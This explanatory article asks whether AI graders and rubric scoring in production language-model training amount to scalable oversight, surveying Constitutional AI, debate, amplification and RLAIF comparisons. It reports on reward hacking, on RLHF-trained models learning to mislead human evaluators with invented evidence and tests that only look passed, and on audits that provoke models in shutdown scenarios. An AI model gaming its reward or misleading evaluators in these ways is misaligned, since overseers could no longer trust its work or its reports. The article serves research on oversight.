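# Whether AI feedback and rubric grading in production training count as scalable oversight

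## AI graders in training and the idea of scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems reliably on work that people cannot judge well unaided. The phrase dates from 2016. Since then, the companies that build large language models have given other AI models much of the work of scoring their models' answers against written principles, lists of criteria or worked solutions. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as scalable oversight in production training, meaning the training of models that a developer releases or uses in its own work. It might instead be a cheap way of marking work that people could have marked themselves. Much of the disagreement is about where the scores come from and what "scalable oversight" means.

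### How a model learns from scores

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. They then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. The model being trained is usually called the policy.

The policy receives a question and writes an answer, or usually several, which can differ because its output is partly random. A scorer gives each answer a number. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with the next question.

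*RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on training with lists of criteria, gives the standard formula. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to maximise the expected score s(x, y), where x is a question from the training set and y is the policy's own answer to it. Group relative policy optimisation, one of the most common algorithms for this, compares answers to the same question. If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, their average is 0.6, so the algorithm makes the 0.9 answer more likely and the 0.3 answer less likely. Answers that score exactly the average have no effect, so the policy would learn nothing if the scorer gave all four answers 0.6.

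Quality enters the formula only through s(x, y). When the score and the quality of the work diverge, training follows the score. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing the task better. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) reproduces a clear example from Atari video games. Researchers froze a model that had learned to score play, then trained a new agent to maximize its scores. As training went on, the model's scores rose while the agent's points in the actual game collapsed.

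### People, reward models, programs and AI graders

The most direct way to score answers is to have a person read and rate each one. But reinforcement learning needs so many answers that this is usually impractical, as Leike and colleagues point out.

The standard remedy is to train a second model to imitate the person's ratings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. A model learned to predict human preferences from these comparisons, and its predictions served as the agent's score. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it some complex new behaviours. The second model is called a reward model, and the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. With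 language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt. Every score still derives from human judgement, but the reward model extrapolates from the few answers people have compared to many more that no one has seen.

For some tasks a simple program can replace both. This requires ground truth, a correct answer or label that someone knows independently of the scorer. The program compares the final line of a maths solution with an answer key, or runs a piece of code against a set of tests. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *RubricHub* (2026) contrasts it with training on human preferences and notes that it is limited because open-ended tasks, such as giving advice, have no answer key.

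An AI grader is a language model that reads a question and an answer and returns a score, or reads two answers and picks the better one. Training signals of this kind are called AI feedback, and reinforcement learning on them is called RLAIF. The earliest well-documented large-scale use was Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for grading its models' conduct against written principles. Many graders now use a rubric, a list of criteria that is usually specific to one question. In the version *RubricArmor* describes, the grader marks each criterion pass or fail and the score is the share of passes, so an answer that meets seven of ten criteria gets 0.7. Other versions give some criteria more weight than others. A person may have written the principles or the rubric, though sometimes a model does, but no person needs to have rated any answers to the question.

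These kinds of scorer can be combined. An AI grader can be given a reference solution, and then it does much the same job as a program with an answer key but accepts more variation in wording. An AI grader can also supply the comparisons used to train a reward model, which then imitates an AI's preferences instead of a person's.

Cost explains much of the shift to AI feedback. In *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course on these methods, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs between one dollar and ten or more, while one AI preference costs under a cent, at least a hundred times less. He says AI feedback became the default after some early debate over whether it worked, and that it worked only once models of the GPT-4 generation arrived, because earlier ones such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were too unreliable to provide supervision. He also passes on a rule of thumb from that debate, that human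 ratings are noisy but have little bias, while AI ratings are consistent but biased. Bias is the more serious problem for training, because the policy learns it, whereas random errors largely cancel out over many thousands of answers. Researchers have measured one such bias, a grader's preference for its own writing.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that AI-made data dominates where models are more reliable than people, but that people are still essential for establishing ground truth and for work at the edge of what models can do. The leading developers also still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

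*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by the training signal they allow. Winning a board game allows an algorithmic signal, since a program can tell who won. Driving well needs a human signal. Designing a transit system may be "beyond human scale", because no single person can take in enough of the problem to judge a proposed solution. Of the scorers described above, programs supply the algorithmic signal, and people and reward models supply the human one. Where an AI grader fits depends on the task. When it marks a reply to a customer's complaint, it supplies a human signal at low cost, since any competent reader could have given the same mark. If it marked a plan for a city's transport, its scores would have to be right even though nobody could easily tell if they were wrong.

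### Two meanings of scalable oversight

The phrase "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which lists practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot's designers want, roughly, for the user to be happy with the result after examining it closely for a few hours. Nobody can spend a few hours on every training example, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether the user seems pleased on walking in or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot trained on these checks may learn to push the mess under the rug. In this original sense, scalable oversight is the problem of getting a system to behave well when the true measure of success takes too much time or effort to apply often.

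In the cleaning-robot example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), the user could find any mess the robot left, but doesn't have the hours to check every attempt. The paper's main remedy is to let the system see its true reward on a small fraction of its attempts and to fill in the rest by other means. The first of these is to train a model that predicts the reward, now called a reward model. By the 2016 meaning, then, ordinary training on human feedback was already an attempt at scalable oversight. A year later, Christiano and colleagues presented their experiment as a way to reduce the human effort that oversight requires.

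Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), most of them at Anthropic, define the problem differently in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They use scalable oversight to mean supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". This supervision must stay reliable once models are broadly at human level and may know things their supervisors do not, or may be trying to mislead them. Extra time does little to help a supervisor who lacks the knowledge to spot an error. Bowman and colleagues expect the eventual techniques to build on human feedback, but do not think its current form will be enough. Because no system yet outperformed people that broadly, they proposed studying the problem by having non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, with experts checking the outcome at the end. They cite the 2016 paper for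 the concept but do not mention that their definition differs.

Some years earlier, the focus had begun to shift from the cost of human judgment to people's ability to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of task: those a person can demonstrate, those a person cannot do but can judge on sight, such as a robot's backflip, and those where a person cannot tell whether an answer is correct even after it is explained. The paper proposes debate for the third kind. It treats the expense of human time separately, and suggests using a reward model in place of the human judge most of the time.

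Current literature uses both meanings, often in one sentence. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces scalable oversight to two practical difficulties: the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes human supervision as "scarce, limited, or less capable" than the system under supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers only to ability, describing techniques that let less capable systems oversee more capable ones.

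The choice of definition matters. A grader that costs a cent and marks exactly as well as a trained person would solve the 2016 problem but not the 2022 one. A method that let an expert judge superhuman work but took a week per answer would solve only the 2022 problem. The older problem is not necessarily the easier one. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compare the two definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* and argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. They also know of no documented case in which a leading developer has used a scalable oversight protocol in production, though that depends on what counts as one.

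### Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling

Researchers usually use the term "scalable oversight protocols" for a small family of proposals, the best known of which date from 2018.

In amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, passes those to copies of the current AI model, and combines the replies into an answer. The model then trains to produce that answer by itself, which makes its copies better helpers in the next round. In the paper's experiments, a hand-written program took the person's place on toy problems such as finding the shortest route through a network. The experiments therefore showed that the training was stable but did not test whether people can break up real questions this way.

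In debate, two AI agents argue before a human judge, who decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and each agent trains to win. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday destination. One agent recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of the passport or know about the express service. The proposal rests on the hope that lying in a debate is harder than exposing a lie.

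Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, trains AI assistants on narrow tasks that a person can rate directly, then uses them to help the person rate harder tasks. To train a model that writes fantasy novels, the person would rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, instead of reading every draft in full. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes by the assistants grow into large ones as the process is repeated on harder tasks.

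*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) observes that each proposal uses AI to strengthen a signal that comes from human judgement. A person with AI help is supposed to judge work that they could not judge alone. With an AI grader in production, by contrast, people usually set the standard beforehand and the grader applies it without them. But to save human time, both the debate paper and the amplification paper also provide for a model that learns to imitate the person and then takes over most of the work. The absence of a person at the moment of scoring therefore cannot be what separates a production grader from these protocols.

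None of the proposals has a long track record. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical, with little testing at scale. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that both debate and giving weaker overseers more computing power might not extend to superhuman systems.

### The generation–verification gap

Every arrangement so far, from the human rater to recursive reward modelling, depends on answers being easier to check than to produce. Solving a sudoku, for example, can take an hour, but anyone can confirm in a minute that a finished grid obeys the rules. The generation–verification gap is how much better a model is at recognising good answers than at producing them. Leike and colleagues make the equivalent claim about people one of their two founding assumptions because, if it holds, a user can train an agent to do things the user cannot.

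Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made the idea measurable. A model writes many answers to each question, a grader scores them, and the low-scoring answers are discarded. The gap is how much better the remaining answers are than the full original set. If 40% of the original answers were correct and 55% of the remaining ones are, the gap is 15 percentage points. A grader that picked at random would produce a gap of zero, and one that tended to prefer wrong answers would produce a negative gap. The gap depends on the writer, the grader and the task, and the same model may be both writer and grader.

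Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. *The Future of Facts* (2026) mentions an earlier test on factual questions in which one model was no better at checking answers than at producing them, but the paper disputes that this is true of factual recall in general. It also cites tasks on which models seem to be better at producing answers than at verifying them. Checking any number of solutions becomes trivial once somebody has written an answer key for a maths contest or a thorough set of tests for a program, but this requires somebody who is able to write the key or the tests.

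## The case against counting production grading, and the case for

On the sceptical view, AI graders in production training make marking cheaper and leave the hard part of oversight untouched. The argument has four steps:

1. Scalable oversight has to work where people cannot judge the answers unaided.
2. In production training, graders score work that people could have checked themselves.
3. The graders are no more capable than the policies they score.
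4. So the success of production grading shows that training labels (the ratings and comparisons that a model learns from) have become cheaper. It does not show that people can now supervise work that was beyond them before.

The first step uses the definition that Bowman and colleagues gave in 2022, so anyone who prefers the older definition, under which cost is the problem, can reject the argument there. The second and third steps are factual claims about current practice. The first two steps are enough to show that production grading has not demonstrated scalable oversight. The third is needed to answer the objection that a grader that marks checkable work well would continue to do so as the work got harder. There is less reason to expect this when the grader is no more capable than the policy.

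*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes much the same distinction. Constitutional AI and other forms of RLAIF change who supplies the labels. Scalable oversight, according to the survey, "operates one level up", because it concerns whether people working with a model can supervise problems on which people alone do badly. The survey also mentions reports that AI labels matched human labels on summarisation and dialogue. A sceptic would expect that result, since any competent reader can judge a summary. An experiment that takes human judgement as its standard also cannot show that a grader judges better than people do.

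### Graders no stronger than the policy

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the grader's reasoning and calibration limit the usefulness of AI feedback. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The survey writes the AI grader's score as R_AI(x) = R*(x) + δ(x), where R*(x) is the true quality of answer x and δ(x) is a bias, such as extra marks for length or a confident tone. Suppose one answer deserves 0.7 and another 0.6, but the second is longer and the grader adds 0.2 for length. The worse answer then scores 0.8, and training makes it more likely. A grader at the policy's own level may also have the same false information as the policy and so pass the same wrong answers.

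None of this settles whether production grading is scalable oversight, because scalable oversight has to work when the supervisor is weaker than the model. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) defines the aim of scalable oversight as enabling "relatively weak overseers" to supervise complex tasks reliably. The judge of a debate may also know much less than the debaters. If a supervisor's weakness disqualified a method, it would disqualify debate and amplification too, leaving the sceptic no examples of scalable oversight to contrast with production grading.

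It is more useful to compare what people can judge with the grader's help to what they can judge without it. Suppose programmers reading long pieces of code find half of the serious errors. A grader working alone finds only 40%, but half of its finds are errors the programmers miss, so together they find 70%. This grader extends oversight even though it is weaker than the programmers and perhaps much weaker than the policy that wrote the code. A second grader that finds exactly the same errors as the programmers would be more capable than the first and far cheaper than a programmer, but it would not help them catch any more errors.

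So a grader's modest ability counts against the practice only if the grader also fails to improve people's ability to judge answers. Ordinary production training is a poor way to test this, because the grader's score goes straight to the training algorithm and nobody needs to judge the same answers with and without the grader's help.

*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of how a grader can help a policy of equal ability. A model that trains on its own judgements of its own answers receives no new information from outside, yet its conduct improves. Young proposes that a model trained on internet text holds more information about human values than it uses when it writes. Most text has little to do with values, so a model that has learned to predict text gives them little weight. A written principle such as "choose the less harmful response" directs the model to use this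 information when it judges answers, and training on those judgements teaches it to use the information in its writing too. The improvement is limited by how well the model's internal representations capture values, and Young expects this limit to rise as models grow.

That ceiling depends on the model and not on its human supervisors, so it could lie above or below what people can judge. The first-step view therefore remains possible. But Young also concedes that there is no guarantee that the principles draw out true values instead of a stand-in that happens to satisfy the prompt. Some principles could even make the model worse without looking malicious, and Young's examples include those that emphasise "authenticity" or "not being preachy". A developer could detect these problems only by checking the judgements with something other than the same model.

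### Production grading as a first step

Several writers class AI feedback as scalable oversight. The survey *AI Alignment* introduces RLxF, where the x stands for a blend of human and AI feedback, and calls it "a fundamental framework for scalable oversight", with RLAIF as one of its branches. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* sorts existing proposals into task decomposition, debate, and feedback from a powerful model that follows human-written principles. The last category fairly describes Constitutional AI. Young says that RLAIF can be seen as "a tractable instance" of recursive supervision, in which a system helps generate its own training signal.

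Classifying AI feedback as scalable oversight is not evidence that it works where people cannot judge, and the three works are fairly cautious on that point. *AI Alignment* says that AI supervision under clear and accessible guidelines may help considerably in achieving scalable oversight, which is weaker than saying it has achieved it. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* lists as unsolved whether one model could give useful feedback on all tasks. The three works do establish that the sceptic uses the term "scalable oversight" more narrowly than much of the literature does.

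Shlegeris (2024) makes a more substantial case in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. Shlegeris, who also worked on the 2018 amplification paper, accepts that scalable oversight has to work even when the AI is very smart and knowledgeable. But he thinks the more central situation is one in which people could understand any one of an AI's actions if they spent long enough on it, but the AI takes too many actions for them to spend that long on each. He thinks most discussions wrongly focus on an extremely powerful AI whose actions have subtle properties that people can't understand. In the situation he considers more central, the purpose of scalable oversight is to get better judgements from a given amount of human time, or equally good judgements from less.

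In an example from the comments under the post, an AI has to fix a bug or add a feature in a codebase. It writes the code, runs tests and submits the change for review. The reviewer has to rate the change and make sure it doesn't introduce a security hole, which requires understanding the relevant existing code, the purpose of the change and the tests the AI added. The reviewer doesn't need to know the best possible solution to judge how good this one is. A competent engineer can review one change this way, but not every attempt in a training run.

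Some actions might be so subtle that checking one would use up the developer's entire budget, and then there is no practical difference between being unable to check it and being unable to pay for the check. Shlegeris expects the dangerous cases to fall well short of this, because he thinks much of the risk from AI comes from early transformative models that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would escape a check that used the whole project's budget, but very plausible that it would escape a check at the price the developer can pay per action.

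That price depends on how many labels training needs. If a developer has $2 million to spend on human labels and needs a million of them, it can pay $2 for each, which buys a quick glance. If it needs only a thousand, it can pay $2,000 for each, which buys perhaps ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. Shlegeris raises the possibility that larger models will learn from fewer examples, in which case the best strategy might be to buy far fewer and much more expensive labels than developers do now. He also wants researchers to plan for a future in which they can still label a few examples themselves, with difficulty and at great expense. Delay is a separate problem. An AI agent may have to wait for a review before it can act, so a fast AI grader has an obvious advantage over a person.

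If Shlegeris is right, cheaper labels can themselves be progress in scalable oversight, and the sceptic's conclusion is much weaker. But a grader improves the trade-off only if its scores are about as good as those from the careful check that nobody can afford. A grader that only matches the quick two-dollar check saves money on oversight that was already too shallow to catch subtle problems. The choice of comparison therefore matters a great deal, and agreement with ordinary paid raters is weak evidence that a grader improves the trade-off.

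Google's Gemini 1.5 gave researchers a practical case to argue about in 2024. The model could take in more than a million tokens (word fragments) at once, as much text as several long books, which a person would need days to read before judging a single answer. Yet Google reported using reinforcement learning from human feedback, with no sign of debate or amplification. An optimistic explanation was that the model had learned what people want from texts the raters could manage and had applied this to much longer ones. A more pessimistic explanation was that developers had not invested enough in scalable oversight or had found it unworkable. Early users also reported that the model made mistakes about long material, including in a summary of a 30-minute video, though nobody could say whether the training had caused them.

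The optimistic reading creates a difficulty for both sides. If a policy can carry good behaviour over from work that people checked to work that nobody checked, its good behaviour on the unchecked work doesn't prove that anyone oversaw it, and a grader that scored that work may not have caused the good behaviour. Some of the researchers also expected chatbots to take over the labelling, leaving people to write instructions in English and spot-check the results. Much production grading now works that way.

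### The circularity objection

The first-step view relies on extending AI supervision from work that people can check to work that they cannot. The online post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* objects that this reasoning is circular. A developer who uses an AI assistant to judge a new system ends up arguing that the new system is safe because the assistant was safe, but the assistant's safety has not been established either. The post calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem and compares it to a proof by induction, which needs a first case and a step from each case to the next. Scalable oversight research works on the step, but according to the post nobody has yet built the safe assistant that would serve as the first case.

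The post therefore recommends that developers train AI to do simpler things robustly, on tasks that people feel they can competently judge, and not aim to build, for example, an AI chief executive. It supports one use of AI-assisted judgement on these simpler tasks. People with and without AI help could each assess a system, and the developer would deploy it only if both groups concluded that it was safe. The circularity does no harm here, because AI help can lead to an extra refusal but cannot overturn a refusal by the people working without it.

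The replies under the post mostly dispute the restraint and don't address the circle. One objection is that the danger comes from how capable a model is, whatever tasks people give it. If developers kept building more capable models but could train them only on measurable real-world outcomes, the models would get steadily better at manipulating those outcomes, which invites reward hacking. Another is that commercial developers will look for ways to train superhuman models anyway, so safety researchers don't need to help them.

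Whether the circle is vicious depends on the first grader. If people write its principles or rubric and check its marks against answers they know are right, its reliability does not rest on any earlier AI. Checkable work, which sceptics hold against production grading, helps here because people can use it to show that the first grader is reliable. But the induction also requires each reliable grader to lead to another. A grader that passed every check on school algebra might still mark research mathematics badly, and later graders that learned from it could inherit the fault.

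### Could people have checked the work?

*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) supports the claim that production graders score work that people could have checked. Leike, who helped propose recursive reward modelling and now works at Anthropic, writes that alignment is still "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman yet and researchers can read and understand what they produce. Researchers rely on this ability to make training data, read records of what models did and evaluate progress. Once models act in ways that researchers cannot follow, he expects the work to feel like raising the score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

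Leike's example of AI grading only partly fits the sceptical view. Anthropic's best overall measure of how well a model behaves comes from automated auditing, in which an AI agent puts the model into a scenario such as an imminent shutdown and tries to make it misbehave. A separate AI judge then assesses the record. Leike calls the measure very imperfect but says it has been useful in guiding the company's work. People can read these records, as the sceptic would point out. But Leike also reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, now does most of the reading, so people already check less of this work than they could.

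Leike reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, meaning difficult work without a clear-cut right answer, even though Anthropic's scalable oversight research focused on them for a good part of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks the company has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques don't help there. This guess points to a problem for the whole field, because researchers need tasks with trustworthy labels to measure whether AI help improves people's judgement, and people tend to need the least help on the tasks they can label reliably.

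He is still optimistic. He thinks developers need a model that does alignment research as well as people do, and don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. He expects people to be able to understand the model's work because alignment research is their own field. Where progress has no ready measure, he suggests writing a rubric, training against it and refining it until it is hard to hack.

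The newest Anthropic model in Leike's evidence is Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and models have improved quickly since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR rates the difficulty of each task by how long people take to finish it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In METR's original tests, the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months, and the update adds tasks that would take people far longer. An expert is likely to need more time to properly review an attempt at a longer task, although a program may still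 be able to test the result.

METR also tried tasks that call for judgement, two of which Newsroom America describes. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, although the newest models reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This second task is close to a direct test of AI models as graders of work with no answer key.

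These results support the sceptic's description of current practice, with one qualification. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites a similar observation by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that AI agents do best on software tasks that take little effort to verify and need little novel thinking. It also cites METR's speculation that companies may already be training on tasks like those in one of its tests. On work that needs judgement, METR still relied on its own staff to judge the results. The qualification is that the staff had to spend expert time on each design, which no developer could do for every answer in a training run.

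*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) shows how much the word "could" matters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained language models on scores that imitated human approval, then measured how well people could judge the outputs. In the reading task, a model answered a two-option question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

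The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model trained on ratings of answers to this kind of question and once with one trained on general preferences from a public chatbot site. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated how the students tested programs. Students in a pilot study wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training score was whether a program passed the two easiest tests.

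| Task and training score | Rise in human approval (points) | Share of judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Share of wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

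The models' actual correctness barely rose in any of the three. After training on the task-specific ratings, people judged the reading answers wrongly 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence for wrong answers. They had also learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the tests people usually write but failed others.

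People could have checked all of this work. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to the reading questions, and people with no time limit also wrote the full sets of programming tests, about 34 for each problem. Wen and colleagues' evaluators lacked time at least as much as ability, which is the situation Shlegeris describes. The task-specific reward model used judgements from people with no time limit, and the policy still learned to mislead. The experiment used small, long-outdated models, so its exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. But it weakens the inference that if people could have checked the work, the grader only saved money. A grader that had caught the errors these evaluators missed would have improved oversight of work well within human ability.

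### Four questions to put to each case

The facts that decide the dispute differ from one grader to the next. Four questions bring them out.

1. Could an unaided person have checked the work? The answer needs a time limit. If a competent reader could have given the same mark in a few minutes, the grader saved money and little else. If an expert would have needed days, a reliable grader has solved the problem as Shlegeris describes it. Only if people could not have judged the work at all does the case meet the 2022 definition.

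2. What advantage did the grader have? A grader no more capable than the policy needs some other help, such as a reference solution, an expert's rubric, the ability to run code, extra time to reason or special training in finding errors. The kind of help affects how far the method can go. A grader that needs a reference solution stops being useful where nobody can write one, whereas one that gains from extra reasoning time might go further.

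3. Who checked the grader? People may have compared its marks with their own, or a program may have compared them with ground truth. If the only check came from another AI, the circularity objection applies. A reader's comment under *Alignment is not solved* adds a reason for concern about that arrangement. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes, while closely related models may all make the same one, so agreement between an AI grader and an AI checker could mean very little.

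4. Was the grader tested where the answer was known but out of the supervisor's reach? Bowman and colleagues designed their experiments around this condition, choosing tasks on which specialists succeed while unaided non-specialists and current models fail. If the grader's marks are right where its supervisors would have gone wrong, it has extended their reach, whatever its rank beside the policy. A good result still concerns problems that some specialist can solve, and applying it to problems that nobody can solve means assuming that the grader stays reliable on harder work.

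## Grading conduct against written principles

The first large case of AI grading in training concerned conduct, specifically whether a chatbot's reply to a harmful request was acceptable. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant that would turn down such requests and explain why, and to do so without asking people to label any answers as harmful. People supplied a short list of written principles, which the paper calls a constitution, and a few worked examples, and language models did the rest of the judging.

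### How Constitutional AI works

The researchers started with a model that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful and nothing else. Such a model helps with harmful requests about as readily as with harmless ones. The training then had two stages.

In the first stage, the model revised its own answers. In the paper's example, a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommended an app. The researchers told the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and it wrote that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then told it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the new version advised against the hack. They ran four rounds of criticism and revision on each of 182,831 requests, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each round. People wrote 42,496 of the requests and a model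 wrote the rest. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones so that it stayed useful.

The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. With large models, asking for a revision immediately worked about as well as asking for a criticism first. So the improvement can't have depended much on the model correctly identifying what was wrong with its answer. Telling the model to be less harmful was enough to get a less harmful answer, which fits Young's theory that a principle brings out something the model already has.

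In the second stage, the model from the first stage wrote two answers to each request, and a separate grader, which the paper calls the feedback model, read both along with one principle. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers presented the answers as options A and B in a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability that the grader gave to each letter. If it gave 60% to A and 20% to B, they would rescale these to 75% and 25% and use them as the label. These labels, which preserved the grader's uncertainty, worked much better than labels of 0 or 1.

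The researchers then trained a reward model, which they call a preference model, on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of how helpful answers were. They used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. People still supplied every helpfulness label, so AI feedback replaced human labels only for harm.

In a variant, the grader reasoned in writing before it chose. The probability it gave each answer was then nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers got better results when they limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

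### The claim about scaling supervision

Bai and colleagues presented the method as a contribution to supervision, alongside more practical aims such as making the rules visible and avoiding new human labelling whenever the rules changed. They used "scaling supervision" to mean techniques in which AI helps people supervise AI more efficiently, with less but higher-quality human input. That is close to the 2016 meaning of scalable oversight. They also thought ordinary training on human feedback was already a step towards this, since a reward model rather than a person produces the scores.

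"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" makes a more cautious claim about systems at or beyond human level. Scaling supervision might provide oversight of these systems if the supervisor's capability can grow in proportion to theirs and the supervisor "remains aligned with our intended goals and constraints". The circularity objection applies to the second condition, because it assumes an aligned supervisor.

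The paper has some evidence on the first condition. The researchers tested models on 438 pairs of answers, having decided in advance which answer in each pair was better. Larger models chose correctly more often, and writing out their reasoning helped them. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. This is evidence that graders improve as models grow, but it doesn't show that they keep pace with the policy, because the test pairs stayed the same while a more capable policy could misbehave in ways that are harder to notice.

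Bai and colleagues also warned that more automation could obscure how decisions are made, and that needing less human feedback makes it easier for a developer to release a system that people have hardly observed. They wrote that their ultimate goal was to make human supervision more efficient and better targeted, not to remove it entirely.

### How people judged the result

Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and picked the better reply at each turn. The researchers converted 10,274 comparisons on helpfulness and 8,135 on harmlessness into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained on AI feedback were less harmful than those trained on human labels for harm. They were also almost never evasive, whereas Anthropic's earlier assistants had often given stock refusals to sensitive questions.

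This comparison is weak evidence that the AI grader judged harm better than people do, because the crowdworkers judged the older models by a different standard from the one those models had learned. The crowdworkers were told to prefer an answer that engaged with the request over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The older models were trained on human labels from a time when Anthropic simply asked workers about harm, and Bai and colleagues suspect that those labels rewarded evasion. The result is better evidence of how easily a developer can change the standard, by rewriting a principle instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

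Some models were also overtrained, and were too harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts or told most of them "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. They could correct the fault because it was obvious to anyone who read a few replies.

That ease of checking settles most of the four questions here. An unaided person could have judged nearly any of these replies in a minute or two, and crowdworkers did judge the outcome. The grader's only advantages were the written principle and, in the variant, some room to reason. The researchers never tested the grader on conduct that its supervisors would have misjudged. Constitutional AI therefore didn't demonstrate scalable oversight by the 2022 definition, but it has a fair claim to have done so by the 2016 definition because it saved human time.

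### AI feedback and human feedback compared

The labels in *Constitutional AI* differed in several ways at once, so the paper couldn't show how much depends on whether a person or a model does the labelling. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google compared the two directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained small PaLM 2 models, once on human preferences and once on the preferences of a much larger PaLM 2 model. The baseline was the same small model before any reinforcement learning. Human raters then judged the results on three tasks.

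| Task | What the raters measured | Baseline | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | How often they preferred the trained model to the baseline | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | How often they preferred the trained model to the baseline | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | Share of replies they considered harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences on summaries and helpful dialogue were not statistically significant. When raters compared the two models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for dialogue. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Using both kinds of labels together worked no better than using human labels alone.

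Lee and colleagues then replaced the large grader with one the same size as the policy. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline 68% of the time, which was not significantly below the 71% for the large grader. This is surprising because the small grader agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78% for the large one and 50% for guessing. Small models tended to favour an answer because of its position in the pair, so the researchers had the grader judge each pair twice, in both orders, and averaged the results. This removes one systematic bias and leaves errors that are closer to random.

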